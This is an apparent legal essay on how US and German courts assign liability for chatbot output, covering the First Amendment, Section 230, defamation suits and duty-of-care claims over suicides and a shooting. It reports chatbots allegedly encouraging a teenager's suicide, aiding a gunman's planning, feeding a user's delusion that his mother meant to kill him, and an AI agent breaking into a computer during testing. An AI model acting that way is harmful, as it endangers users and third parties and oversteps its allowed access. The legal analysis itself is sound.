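The First Amendment does not protect every use of words. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker directs the words at producing imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it.

The Osbourne song failed this test easily, since the artist had recorded it years earlier for the general public. A chatbot's reply can be far more immediate, but it is hard to say that anyone directed it at causing harm, because the model has no human intentions and the company aimed to keep people using the app. Suicide is also not generally a crime in the United States, so a court may doubt that encouraging it counts as advocating lawless action.

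Even if a model's output is speech, a person who used the same words might be liable. In *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), Massachusetts's highest court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a woman who, at 17, had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect her words because they were integral to a crime. But Carter knew the danger her boyfriend was in, and a claimant would have to show that an AI company had comparable knowledge.

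For victims of an attack, the most useful precedent is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). After a contract killer followed a murder manual, the victims' families sued its publisher for aiding and abetting. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case go forward, holding that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions from someone who intends to help criminals. The parties settled before trial.

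*Rice* is a narrow exception. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin had conceded that it intended to help would-be murderers. The judges thought a jury could also infer that intent from the book and its marketing, but they distinguished publishers who merely foresee that somebody may misuse their work. OpenAI will not make Paladin's concession, and most people use ChatGPT lawfully. Tone argues that a developer whose model can explain almost anything has much less reason to foresee a particular attack than the publisher of a guide to attacking a particular building. He adds that in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided terrorists, because the claimants complained mostly about Twitter's failure to act.

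But unlike a chatbot, the manual in *Rice* could not take in information about its reader. If a user has told a chatbot about a target and a plan, and the chatbot keeps helping, it acts more like an accomplice than a library. Even Tone accepts that courts distinguish general information from informed collaboration.

The suits over the Florida State University shooting may test this distinction. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In autumn 2026 a victim's widow told the court that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, Law360 reported.

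The emphasis on conduct is sensible. PBS News' *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* describes one safeguard that the *Joshi* complaint demands, a way of alerting someone that the police may need to investigate. This safeguard would not remove anything from ChatGPT's answers, so a judge could consider it without deciding whether the answers were speech. OpenAI could object that the requirement would compel it to speak and reduce users' privacy. It would be much harder to argue that ChatGPT should have refused an ordinary-sounding question about the campus, because the same answer is harmless to nearly everyone who asks.

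### What a court would decide next

Even if a court holds that the output is speech, the company can still lose. The court must then choose what American lawyers call the level of scrutiny, which is how closely it will examine the liability. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling interest and must restrict no more speech than necessary. California lost *Brown* under this test, partly because its studies did not prove that violent games make children aggressive.

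Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. According to AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, a rule must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, must not burden much more speech than it needs to, and must leave people other adequate ways to communicate. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny in 2025 when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites.

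The choice between the two depends mainly on whether a rule applies because of what the words mean. The table applies that principle to safeguards a claimant might say the company should have built. No court has settled these classifications for chatbots.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on the content? | Likely level of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Age check before companion features | No, if it covers all conversations | Intermediate |
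| Forced break after several hours of use | No | Intermediate |
| Notice that the user is talking to software | It requires the company to state a fact | Intermediate or lower |
| Crisis line when a user writes about suicide | Yes | Possibly strict |
| Refusal to encourage suicide or help plan an attack | Yes | Strict, unless an exception such as *Rice* applies |

This creates a conflict with product law. Redirecting a user in crisis may be the safest alternative design, but it works by reading the conversation. A claimant could answer that redirection gives the user extra information, favours no opinion and serves a compelling interest in saving lives. The claimant may also have better evidence than California had in *Brown*, because a company can compare how users fare with and without the safeguard.

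Private damages claims do not always fit this framework. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that people who had picketed a soldier's funeral did not have to pay damages to his father, largely because their signs addressed matters of public concern. It added that speech on purely private matters often receives less protection. A chatbot's intimate conversation with one teenager is highly private. If a court decides that the output is speech, this may be the claimants' most promising argument, because they would not have to prove incitement.

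Plaintiffs would also have to limit the grounds on which the jury can find liability. A general finding of negligence could mean that jurors thought the age check was inadequate, or just that they hated what the chatbot wrote. The judge could tell jurors to ignore content, as Judge Kuhl did, and also ask them to name the feature that made the company liable. A verdict that names the feature would be easier to defend on appeal.

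The defence is weaker when an AI system acts. Tone accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with an agent that breaks into someone's computer, as OpenAI's did during testing in 2026. He notes that the same model may both answer questions and carry out tasks, so courts would have to decide whether each claim against it targets expression or action.

### Section 230 and text that nobody else wrote

Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", which the statute defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online. Two parties can therefore be providers of the same text, and a company that helped develop it is not protected just because the other party did too. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a housing website lost its protection for part of its service because it required users to disclose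 characteristics such as their sex by choosing from a list of answers. The Ninth Circuit held that a website helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

A model that composes a new sentence contributes much more than a list of answers does. AI companies can reply that the model only rearranges what other people wrote in its training data, and that the user asked for the result. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Baughman (2026) answers with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also make sentences out of words and patterns they have met before, and that this does not excuse them. She also argues that immunity would leave the victim of a chatbot's invention with no author to sue, whereas the victim of an unlawful post can sue whoever wrote it. When she wrote in February 2026, no court had expressly extended Section 230 immunity to generated text.

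Most defendants have not relied on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a law firm briefing from April 2026, found that courts were mostly handling chatbot cases under ordinary liability rules, without discussing the statute. The most informative rulings on Section 230 came from two suits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court for northern California decided *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* and *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* on the same day, 24 March 2026, with different results (Smith, Mottahed and Fisher, 2026, *How to Survive a Section 230 Defense*). In both, the claimants had lost money in schemes to inflate the price of Chinese penny stocks. One advertisement in *Bouck* appeared to show the television investor Kevin O'Leary promoting a private group for stock tips (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance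 to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*). Seeborg is also hearing *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

| | *Bouck* | *Suddeth* |
|---|---|---|
| What Meta allegedly did | Its AI tool generated text and images for the advertisements | Its software spread advertisements that the scammers had made |
| Section 230 | Did not block the claims at that stage | Blocked the claims |
| Judge's reason | Meta allegedly helped to create the false statements | Meta supplied neutral tools, and the scammers alone chose the content |

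Meta argued in *Bouck* that the scammers had supplied the message. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without their "inspiration", but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". If other judges apply this reasoning to chatbots, an answer will not count as the user's own information just because the user asked the question. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests a possible reading in which Section 230 still covers a model that repeats a source or the user word for word, but not one that writes something new. Summaries fall in between, so a claimant should be ready to show that the harmful part did not appear in any source.

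In June Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a federal law that bars many state-law claims over false statements connected with buying securities. The claimants had overcome Section 230 by alleging that Meta made false statements, and that allegation brought their claims within the securities law. In July another judge of the same court dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

The securities law does not affect a claim over a suicide or a shooting. Meta could not easily have called the advertisements protected speech, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud. But a chatbot's conversation with a distressed user may not fall under any such exception.

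## Deciding whose statement the output is

Families who sue over a suicide usually try to keep the chatbot's words out of the case, but a person whom a chatbot has falsely called a rapist cannot, because the claim is based on those words. The claim is usually defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages a person's reputation. To win, the claimant must persuade a court to hold the AI company responsible for the statement. Product law rarely helps, because strict product liability covers harm to people and property, which normally excludes damage to reputation.

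### What the claimant has to prove

State law sets the elements of defamation. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, an opinion of the Delaware Superior Court, lists five for that state:

1. The statement is defamatory, meaning that it tends to harm someone's reputation.
2. The defendant published it, which requires only that it reached one person other than the claimant.
3. It refers to the claimant.
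4. The recipient would understand it as defamatory.
5. It injured the claimant. For some kinds of accusation Delaware does not require proof of a specific loss, whereas Tennessee never presumes damage.

The First Amendment adds a requirement of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", a misleading term that means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The proof must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), states may set a lower standard for private claimants but must require at least negligence. If the defendant is an organisation, a public figure must show that the particular people responsible for the publication had actual malice. At a newspaper, these are typically the reporter and the editor.

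Nobody at an AI company writes a model's output or reads it before the user does. The claimant therefore has to find fault in something people did earlier, such as releasing a model they knew to be unreliable, or in something they failed to do after a complaint.

The release of a model is a weak basis for actual malice, as an example with invented figures shows. If a chatbot answers a billion questions about named people in a year, and one answer in 100,000 contains a damaging falsehood, the company can be certain that the chatbot will produce 10,000 such falsehoods. But actual malice concerns the particular statement, and the chance that any one answer contains such a falsehood is 0.001%, so nobody at the company has reason to think that a given answer is probably false. Negligence suits these facts better, because the jury can consider the care the company took over the whole system. The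 claimant must then say what further care would have been reasonable, given that every known model makes some mistakes.

If a man complains to the company and shows that eight of its chatbot's last ten answers about him were false, the staff can no longer assume that the next one will be true. But the model generates new text each time, so no one could predict from a warning about an invented criminal conviction that it would later invent an ex-wife.

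### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington State's attorney general. Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them correctly. When he then gave it a link to the complaint, ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but it produced a summary when he tried again. According to this summary, the foundation was accusing its treasurer, Mark Walters, of embezzlement. Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had never been its treasurer, and the real complaint did not mention him. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

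Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court granted OpenAI summary judgment in *Walters v. OpenAI*, on several grounds:

1. **A reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact.** ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link, and OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT might give inaccurate information about people. Riehl also had the real complaint, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and did not believe the accusation.
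2. **Walters did not prove negligence.** He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert on its efforts to reduce errors. The judge declined to treat the release of an imperfect model as negligent in itself, because OpenAI would then be liable for every mistake.
3. **He did not prove actual malice.** The judge considered him a public figure. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent facts, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this output would probably be false.
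4. **He could not recover damages.** He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had not asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages.

The facts strongly favoured OpenAI, since the only reader was a sceptical editor with the original document in front of him. The first ground will be much weaker when someone asks a search engine about a builder, reads one confidently worded paragraph and hires somebody else. The rulings on negligence and actual malice matter more to later claimants, because they do not depend on whether the reader believed the output.

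### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who lives in Tennessee, relies on having complained to Google before suing. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was falsely tying him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 he posted again, and two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Google's legal department received further written complaints from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025.

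All 22 statements in the lawsuit date from after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Answers that Google's AI tools gave users allegedly included claims that women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had shot a man in the leg. Four of the 22 statements placed him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says the tools fabricated all of this, along with the sources they cited, and Google does not claim that any of it is true.

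On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the claim. Most of the ruling follows from Delaware's pleading standard, under which a complaint survives if success is "reasonably conceivable". That standard is closer to possibility than the federal plausibility standard is.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. He described two people who had approached him, one to ask about assault allegations and one who believed he had been at the riot, but he did not name them. He also relied on the chatbot's output, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe this answer while calling the chatbot's other answers about him lies. The judge replied that it was at least possible that the chatbot tracked its users and had counted them correctly.

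The number is very weak evidence. A chatbot ordinarily cannot see other people's conversations, and a model that invents criminal convictions can also invent a count of its readers. But the allegation allows Starbuck to reach discovery, where Google's records may show how many people received the statements. His lawyer accepted that Starbuck will eventually have to name the two people he met so that Google can question them.

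The judge was equally generous to Starbuck on actual malice. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google blamed manipulative prompts. The judge called Starbuck's theory "sensational" but would not rule out, before seeing any evidence, that the chatbot understood its own design and had described it accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes using a chatbot's words against its maker in this way as a novel way to prove actual malice.

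The letters to Google's legal department are a sounder basis for arguing that Google knew. Neither side gave the court copies, so the judge assumed in Starbuck's favour that the letters might have identified the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people who could stop them. If the letters mentioned the Capitol riot, the four later statements about it would be his best evidence that somebody at Google knew. If they covered only Bard's 2023 output, they would prove much less. Google also argued that the legal department is not responsible for the output, but the judge was not convinced at this stage, since running such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

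Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but the judge distinguished it, mainly because the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, on evidence about what the warnings said and who had seen them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement. Google's warnings may still defeat the claim later.

Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output "can be defamatory", and the judge did not decide whether an AI company can defame anyone through its model. Google's three arguments concerned publication, actual malice and damages, so the ruling does not settle any Section 230 question either. Starbuck's previous AI case produced no ruling. He sued Meta in the same court in April 2025 over similar falsehoods, and Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI.

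### Two more claims against Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a claim that avoids several of Walters's problems. It sued Google in March 2025, alleging that AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google places above its search results, included a statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement, so it can point to readers who believed the statement and to lost money. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, negligence will be enough. No court appears to have ruled on the merits by early December 2026.

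James Keene's claim has gone further. While in prison, Keene helped the FBI by befriending a suspected serial killer, a story Apple TV later dramatised in *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September and that Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October. He alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia for the life sentence although its article did not mention one. The model may have confused him with the man he befriended. He also says false statements continued into late September 2026, long after he had told Google about them.

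### The Munich ruling

German claimants can get a court order against a false statement without proving fault. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the courts ask whether the defendant interfered with the claimant's rights directly or indirectly. A company that makes its own statement interferes directly, while a search engine that lists other people's pages interferes only indirectly and has to act only after notice of an obvious violation.

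In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews. Two publishing companies brought the case, one of which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam. The overview then answered yes, the shop was known for dubious business practices, and associated the publishers with subscription traps run by unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

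The publishers complained by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A similar overview still appeared on 10 February.

The judges held that the overviews were Google's own content. Google's AI had summarised the results in its own words and under its own headings, and had added advice on what customers should do. Most importantly, the overviews contained a claimed connection that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

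Google relied on decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice that limit a search engine's duty to check what it displays. The LG München I judges answered that those decisions protect search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, whereas people can manage without AI summaries. They added that Google could compare its own summary with the pages behind it, while a search engine cannot investigate other people's websites. The publishers also had nobody else to sue, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the judges reasoned, victims of less obvious falsehoods would have no remedy.

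Google also argued that users know to check AI answers against the links. The judges applied a press-law rule that a newspaper can be liable for a misleading front page even if the article inside corrects it. They found nothing in the overview to indicate that it might be unreliable, and noted that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In *Walters*, by contrast, the warnings helped OpenAI because Riehl had seen them and had good reason to heed them.

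The judges accepted that Google could in principle rely on freedom of expression. They classified the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a false statement of fact. But they gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and expressed no person's conviction. The opinion also rested on a false factual claim, the supposed link to the other companies.

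Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The publishers lost on a few points. For example, they failed to prove that a claim about their working with a debt-collection agency was false. They had the burden of proof because the claim was not damaging enough to shift it to Google (PPC Land). The order is preliminary, and Google said in June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal ruling appears to have followed.

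### The Berlin ruling

Four days later, in LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court refused to attribute the same feature's output to Google. A perfume distributor objected that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot within the search engine, answered requests for "scent twins" of its brands with lists of cheaper imitations and links to their sellers. The distributor sued for trade mark infringement and unfair competition but did not allege that the lists were false.

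European trade mark law required the distributor to show that Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication and controlled that use. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user sees the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. They also found that the text depends on what other people have published and that Google does not steer what it says. The distributor had no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers. The unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume distributor are not competitors. No appeal appears to have been reported.

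Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. *KI Flash* (2026), a briefing by the German law firm SKW Schwarz, considers them compatible because the Berlin texts largely followed the search results and the Munich texts went well beyond them. That explains the outcomes, and the courts also applied different legal tests. But they disagreed about the facts of the technology too. The Munich judges thought that readers take an overview as a complete answer and that Google controls the system behind it. The Berlin judges thought that readers see a summary of other people's pages and that Google does not determine its content. They added that their view of readers would hold even if the AI did not expressly refer to its source.

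*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from another firm, Grünecker, prefers the Berlin view. It argues that if providers had to answer for every generated sentence, they would restrict their tools too much. It also points out that a recent EU code of practice on AI-generated content deals with transparency and risk management and does not treat all output as authored by the provider. The code is weak support, since a rule about labelling does not decide who compensates a person libelled by the labelled text. The worry about excessive caution is more serious, but the Munich judges partly met it by leaving open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. They did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained.

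Other German courts have mostly tended to agree with the Munich court. Vetrugno cites a Hamburg ruling against a chatbot's fabrication and a Frankfurt decision of September 2025 that accepted liability in principle. The Frankfurt claimant lost because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may therefore rule on AI output before Google's Munich appeal reaches it.

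The Munich publishers got their order within four months of complaining, partly because they did not have to prove fault. Claimants in the United States cannot easily get such an order because courts there are reluctant to forbid a defendant to repeat particular words, especially before trial. Defamation claimants there mostly seek damages instead, and must prove fault to get them.

### A product that makes statements

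The product claims in cases like *Garcia* and the defamation claims in cases like *Starbuck* are compatible, because a product claim concerns the design of the system and a defamation claim concerns a particular sentence. Similarly, a patient can sue a drug company over the design of a dangerous pill, and a rival can sue the same company if the leaflet in the box falsely accuses the rival of selling poison.

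One conversation with a chatbot could support both an injury claim and a libel claim. Suppose a chatbot encourages a user's delusion that a named neighbour is spying on him, and the user attacks the neighbour. The neighbour could sue for the physical injury, arguing that the app lacked a reasonable safeguard, and for libel over the accusation of spying. Only the libel claim would require proof that the chatbot wrote something false, and it could succeed even if the attack had never happened.

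Pleading both product liability and defamation lets the company argue, as FIRE did in *Garcia*, that the claimant has admitted the output is speech. American courts let claimants plead inconsistent theories in the alternative, but it is safer to base each claim on different facts, such as the missing safeguard for the injury claim and the accusation for the libel claim. Public figures cannot avoid having to prove actual malice by renaming the claim. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a public figure who sues over a parody for emotional distress must still prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice. A court would probably apply the same rule to Starbuck if he pleaded that Gemini was a defective product because it produced false statements about him.

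### Can output be protected speech but not the company's statement?

A developer can take both positions without contradicting itself if it relies on its users' right to receive the output. Booksellers have a similar status. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. It reasoned that under such a rule booksellers would sell only the books they had inspected, and the public would have less to read. The Constitution thus protects the sale of a book even though the seller did not write it, and the seller is generally liable for a libel in the book only if they knew or had reason to know it was there.

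Comparing AI companies to booksellers gives them only limited help, because a generated falsehood, unlike a book, may have no separate author to sue. A bookseller can also become liable after learning of the libel. If a court treated Google like a bookseller, Starbuck's letters to its legal department would matter even more. Section 230 has largely protected online services from such liability after notice for their users' posts.

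A developer contradicts itself if it claims a model's output as its own expression and then disowns a libel in that output. American judges can stop a party from reversing a position that won it an earlier case, so an AI company that defeats a claim over a suicide by calling the output its own expression may have trouble disowning the output in a later defamation case. The company could avoid the contradiction by claiming only its general policies as expression, but it would then have no speech right of its own in a dispute over one false sentence about Keene.

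Claimants have a similar difficulty. The actual-malice rule exists to protect speech. If AI output were not speech, as Garcia argued, courts would have little reason to apply the rule, and a public figure like Starbuck would have much less to prove. Yet his claim depends on treating the same output as a statement by Google. The Munich judges show one way to hold both views. They attributed the words to Google because it controls the system, and gave its freedom of expression less weight because no person held the opinion. An American judge could not simply copy this, since *Sullivan* does not let courts weigh a speaker's interest case by case. The judge could still accept that whether a company controls the output is a separate question from whether anyone holds the opinion it expresses.

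### The possible speakers

Courts could attribute a generated statement in five ways.

| Whose statement? | Where the answer fits best | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The company's | The model composed something that its sources do not contain | The victim can sue someone with money and control over the system, who can also use a speaker's defences |
| The user's | The user deliberately provoked the statement or repeated it to others | The company escapes liability for manipulated output |
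| The source's author | The model repeated a source accurately | The victim sues the author, as with an ordinary search result |
| Nobody's | The model produced a random error that no one could have expected | The victim bears the loss |
| The model's | Nowhere under present law | The victim has a defendant with no money and no legal existence |

In most defamation cases, it is hard to treat the output as the user's statement, because the user is normally the one who received the falsehood. Riehl asked for a summary, not an accusation against Walters. Blaming the user makes more sense if the user set out to produce the statement. In a 2025 copyright case, a Munich court held a model's operator responsible for output that followed simple prompts, but accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes the output. Google made a related argument about the chatbot's supposed admissions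 to Starbuck.

Blaming the source fails when the model invented the claim. Wikipedia's editors did not say that Keene was serving a life sentence, and the law firm in the Munich case did not write about the publishers. If an overview combines two true statements from different pages into a false one, neither page's author has libelled anyone.

If the output counted as nobody's statement, a company could avoid liability for a libel by automating the writing. The view has some appeal because it matches how the text was produced, and it is easier to defend for a first, isolated error than for one that continues after a complaint. But courts can already draw that distinction through the fault requirement, by holding that the words are the company's and still refusing damages when nobody there was careless.

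Attributing the statement to the model would help only the company. A model cannot own property or appear in court, and Air Canada failed when it seemed to suggest that its chatbot was responsible for itself. Starbuck comes closest to treating a model as a person, because he offers its "admission" as if it came from an insider. If the model's words count as Google's own, he may be able to use the admission against Google, but that would not make it true. He would still need a document or a human witness to show what people at Google knew.

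When a model writes something new, the output is therefore best treated as the company's statement, and the fault rules can protect the company from paying for every error. In the most promising test case, the model would accuse a private claimant of something that appears in no source and repeat the accusation after a clear complaint, and the claimant could name a customer who believed it. The Munich publishers had an invented accusation and an ignored complaint, and Wolf River says it lost customers.

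## Proving a duty of care

In a negligence case, the judge has to decide which of those harmed the company was legally obliged to protect. A claimant outside that group loses even if everything in the complaint is true. If a company is careless with a chatbot, the harm may reach the user, a stranger whom the user attacks, the stranger's employer and the employer's customers. Libel has a narrower group of possible victims because the false statement has to be about somebody.

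### How judges decide

Courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, what relationship the parties had, and whether a duty would create too much liability. English judges often start from *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), which sets out similar factors. A California statute makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care, and judges use the factors in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) to decide whether to make an exception. These include the burden on the defendant, the consequences for the community and the availability of insurance.

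The relationship between the parties matters most when the defendant failed to help. A driver owes a duty of care to every pedestrian nearby, but in most American states a bystander has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger. A special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils, creates a duty to help. Many disputes about duty in chatbot cases are about whether the company increased a danger or only failed to prevent harm. The claimant says the chatbot made a dangerous person more dangerous, and the company says it merely failed to stop somebody else's crime.

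Courts have long feared unlimited liability. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Cardozo held the carmaker liable for negligence to a buyer with whom it had no contract. But in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), he refused to make careless accountants liable for negligence to everyone who relied on their figures, warning of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

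Judges also decide duty in general terms. In *Social Media Cases* (2024), Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court quotes California's supreme court as saying that duty must be decided at a "higher level of generality" than a jury's questions about carelessness and causation. In a shooting case, the judge therefore asks whether companies like OpenAI should owe any duty to people whom their users attack, rather than whether OpenAI should have spotted this gunman. This generality makes a ruling on duty valuable to a test case's backers if they win it and harmful to them if they lose.

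### Users

Users can prove a duty most easily. Manufacturers have owed their consumers a duty since *Donoghue*, and K.G.M. won against Meta and YouTube on negligence alone. In Florida, *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) imposes a duty on anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk". Judge Conway let Garcia's negligence claim proceed because, as alleged, Character Technologies had created such a risk by releasing its app to the public.

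In a suicide case, the company's strongest argument is that courts have rarely held anyone responsible for preventing another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's supreme court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It limited such duties mainly to hospitals and professionals who had taken charge of a patient. A chatbot in which people confide looks rather like the pastors, but *Nally* helps the company only against claims about what the chatbot failed to do. If a family can show that the chatbot encouraged their son's suicide, the company's position is closer to that of someone who carelessly caused harm than someone who failed to prevent it.

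Claimants can also argue negligent undertaking. A person who has no duty to help but chooses to do so must use reasonable care if helping badly increases the danger or if people rely on the help. For example, a town does not have to put a lifeguard on its beach, but if it does, parents may let their children swim there because they are relying on the lifeguard.

*Vandana Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, alleges that OpenAI "voluntarily undertook a duty to warn the public" about dangers it knew of. This broad theory is weak because a general commitment to safety is not a service on which a particular person relied. A user's family could plead a narrower version. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot directs suicidal teenagers to a crisis line, a mother allows her son to use it for that reason, and the safeguard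 fails after hours of conversation. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions", according to the complaint in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*. A parent who had relied on an earlier, unqualified assurance would have a much better claim than the general public.

### Tarasoff and the people whom users attack

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

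In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court noted that people ordinarily have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those it endangers. The court made an exception for therapists because of their relationship with their patients. A therapist who knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, even if the therapist has no relationship with that victim.

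An AI company has not agreed to treat anyone, though it may see more of a user's private thoughts than a therapist does, and no profession has set standards for predicting violence from chat logs. Courts have also kept *Tarasoff* narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court that decided *Tarasoff* found no duty to warn a neighbourhood about a released offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty even on a psychiatrist. The state's legislature later required mental-health professionals to report certain specific threats to the police.

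A claimant can avoid *Tarasoff* by arguing that the company helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's supreme court upheld the verdict against the station. The court did not require a special relationship, because the station's own broadcasts had created the risk.

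Negligent entrustment, the claim against someone who hands a dangerous thing to an obviously dangerous person, works in a similar way. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's supreme court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a drunk customer who then shot his former girlfriend. The argument for a duty is stronger against OpenAI, because it can close an account at any time, whereas K-Mart lost control of the rifle once it sold it. OpenAI can reply that this tort covers only things people lend or sell, which again raises the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

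### What OpenAI knew in three disputes

The Florida State University attack in April 2025 killed two people, Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales, and injured five. Chabba was on campus on business for a catering company. His widow's complaint alleges that the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning to hurt people. She says ChatGPT should have stopped helping him and sent the conversations to a human reviewer. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

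In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit, denying that it could have known of the plan or had a duty to warn, according to Law360. It had already said that ChatGPT provided only publicly available information (The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*). That argument is stronger on causation than on duty, since the seller in *Kitchen* owed a duty even though the rifle was also available in other shops.

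The argument about what OpenAI knew is more serious. FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit* reports that court records cited in the complaint show more than 16,000 interactions over about 18 months, or roughly 30 a day. No employee could read that much for every user, but OpenAI's software processed each message to answer it. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees know, but a model is not an employee. The widow therefore needs the court to hold that OpenAI should have looked at the messages. Her negligent-entrustment claim alleges "constructive knowledge", meaning what a careful company would have found out.

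The estates of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, a bystander, have each sued over their deaths, with largely the same claims. Soelberg's estate says that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that his family was spying on him and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Judge Seeborg let the son's federal case run alongside the mother's state case, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. One important reason was that failure to warn depends on which risk the company knew about, and the risk that Soelberg would hurt himself may differ from the risk that he would hurt Adams.

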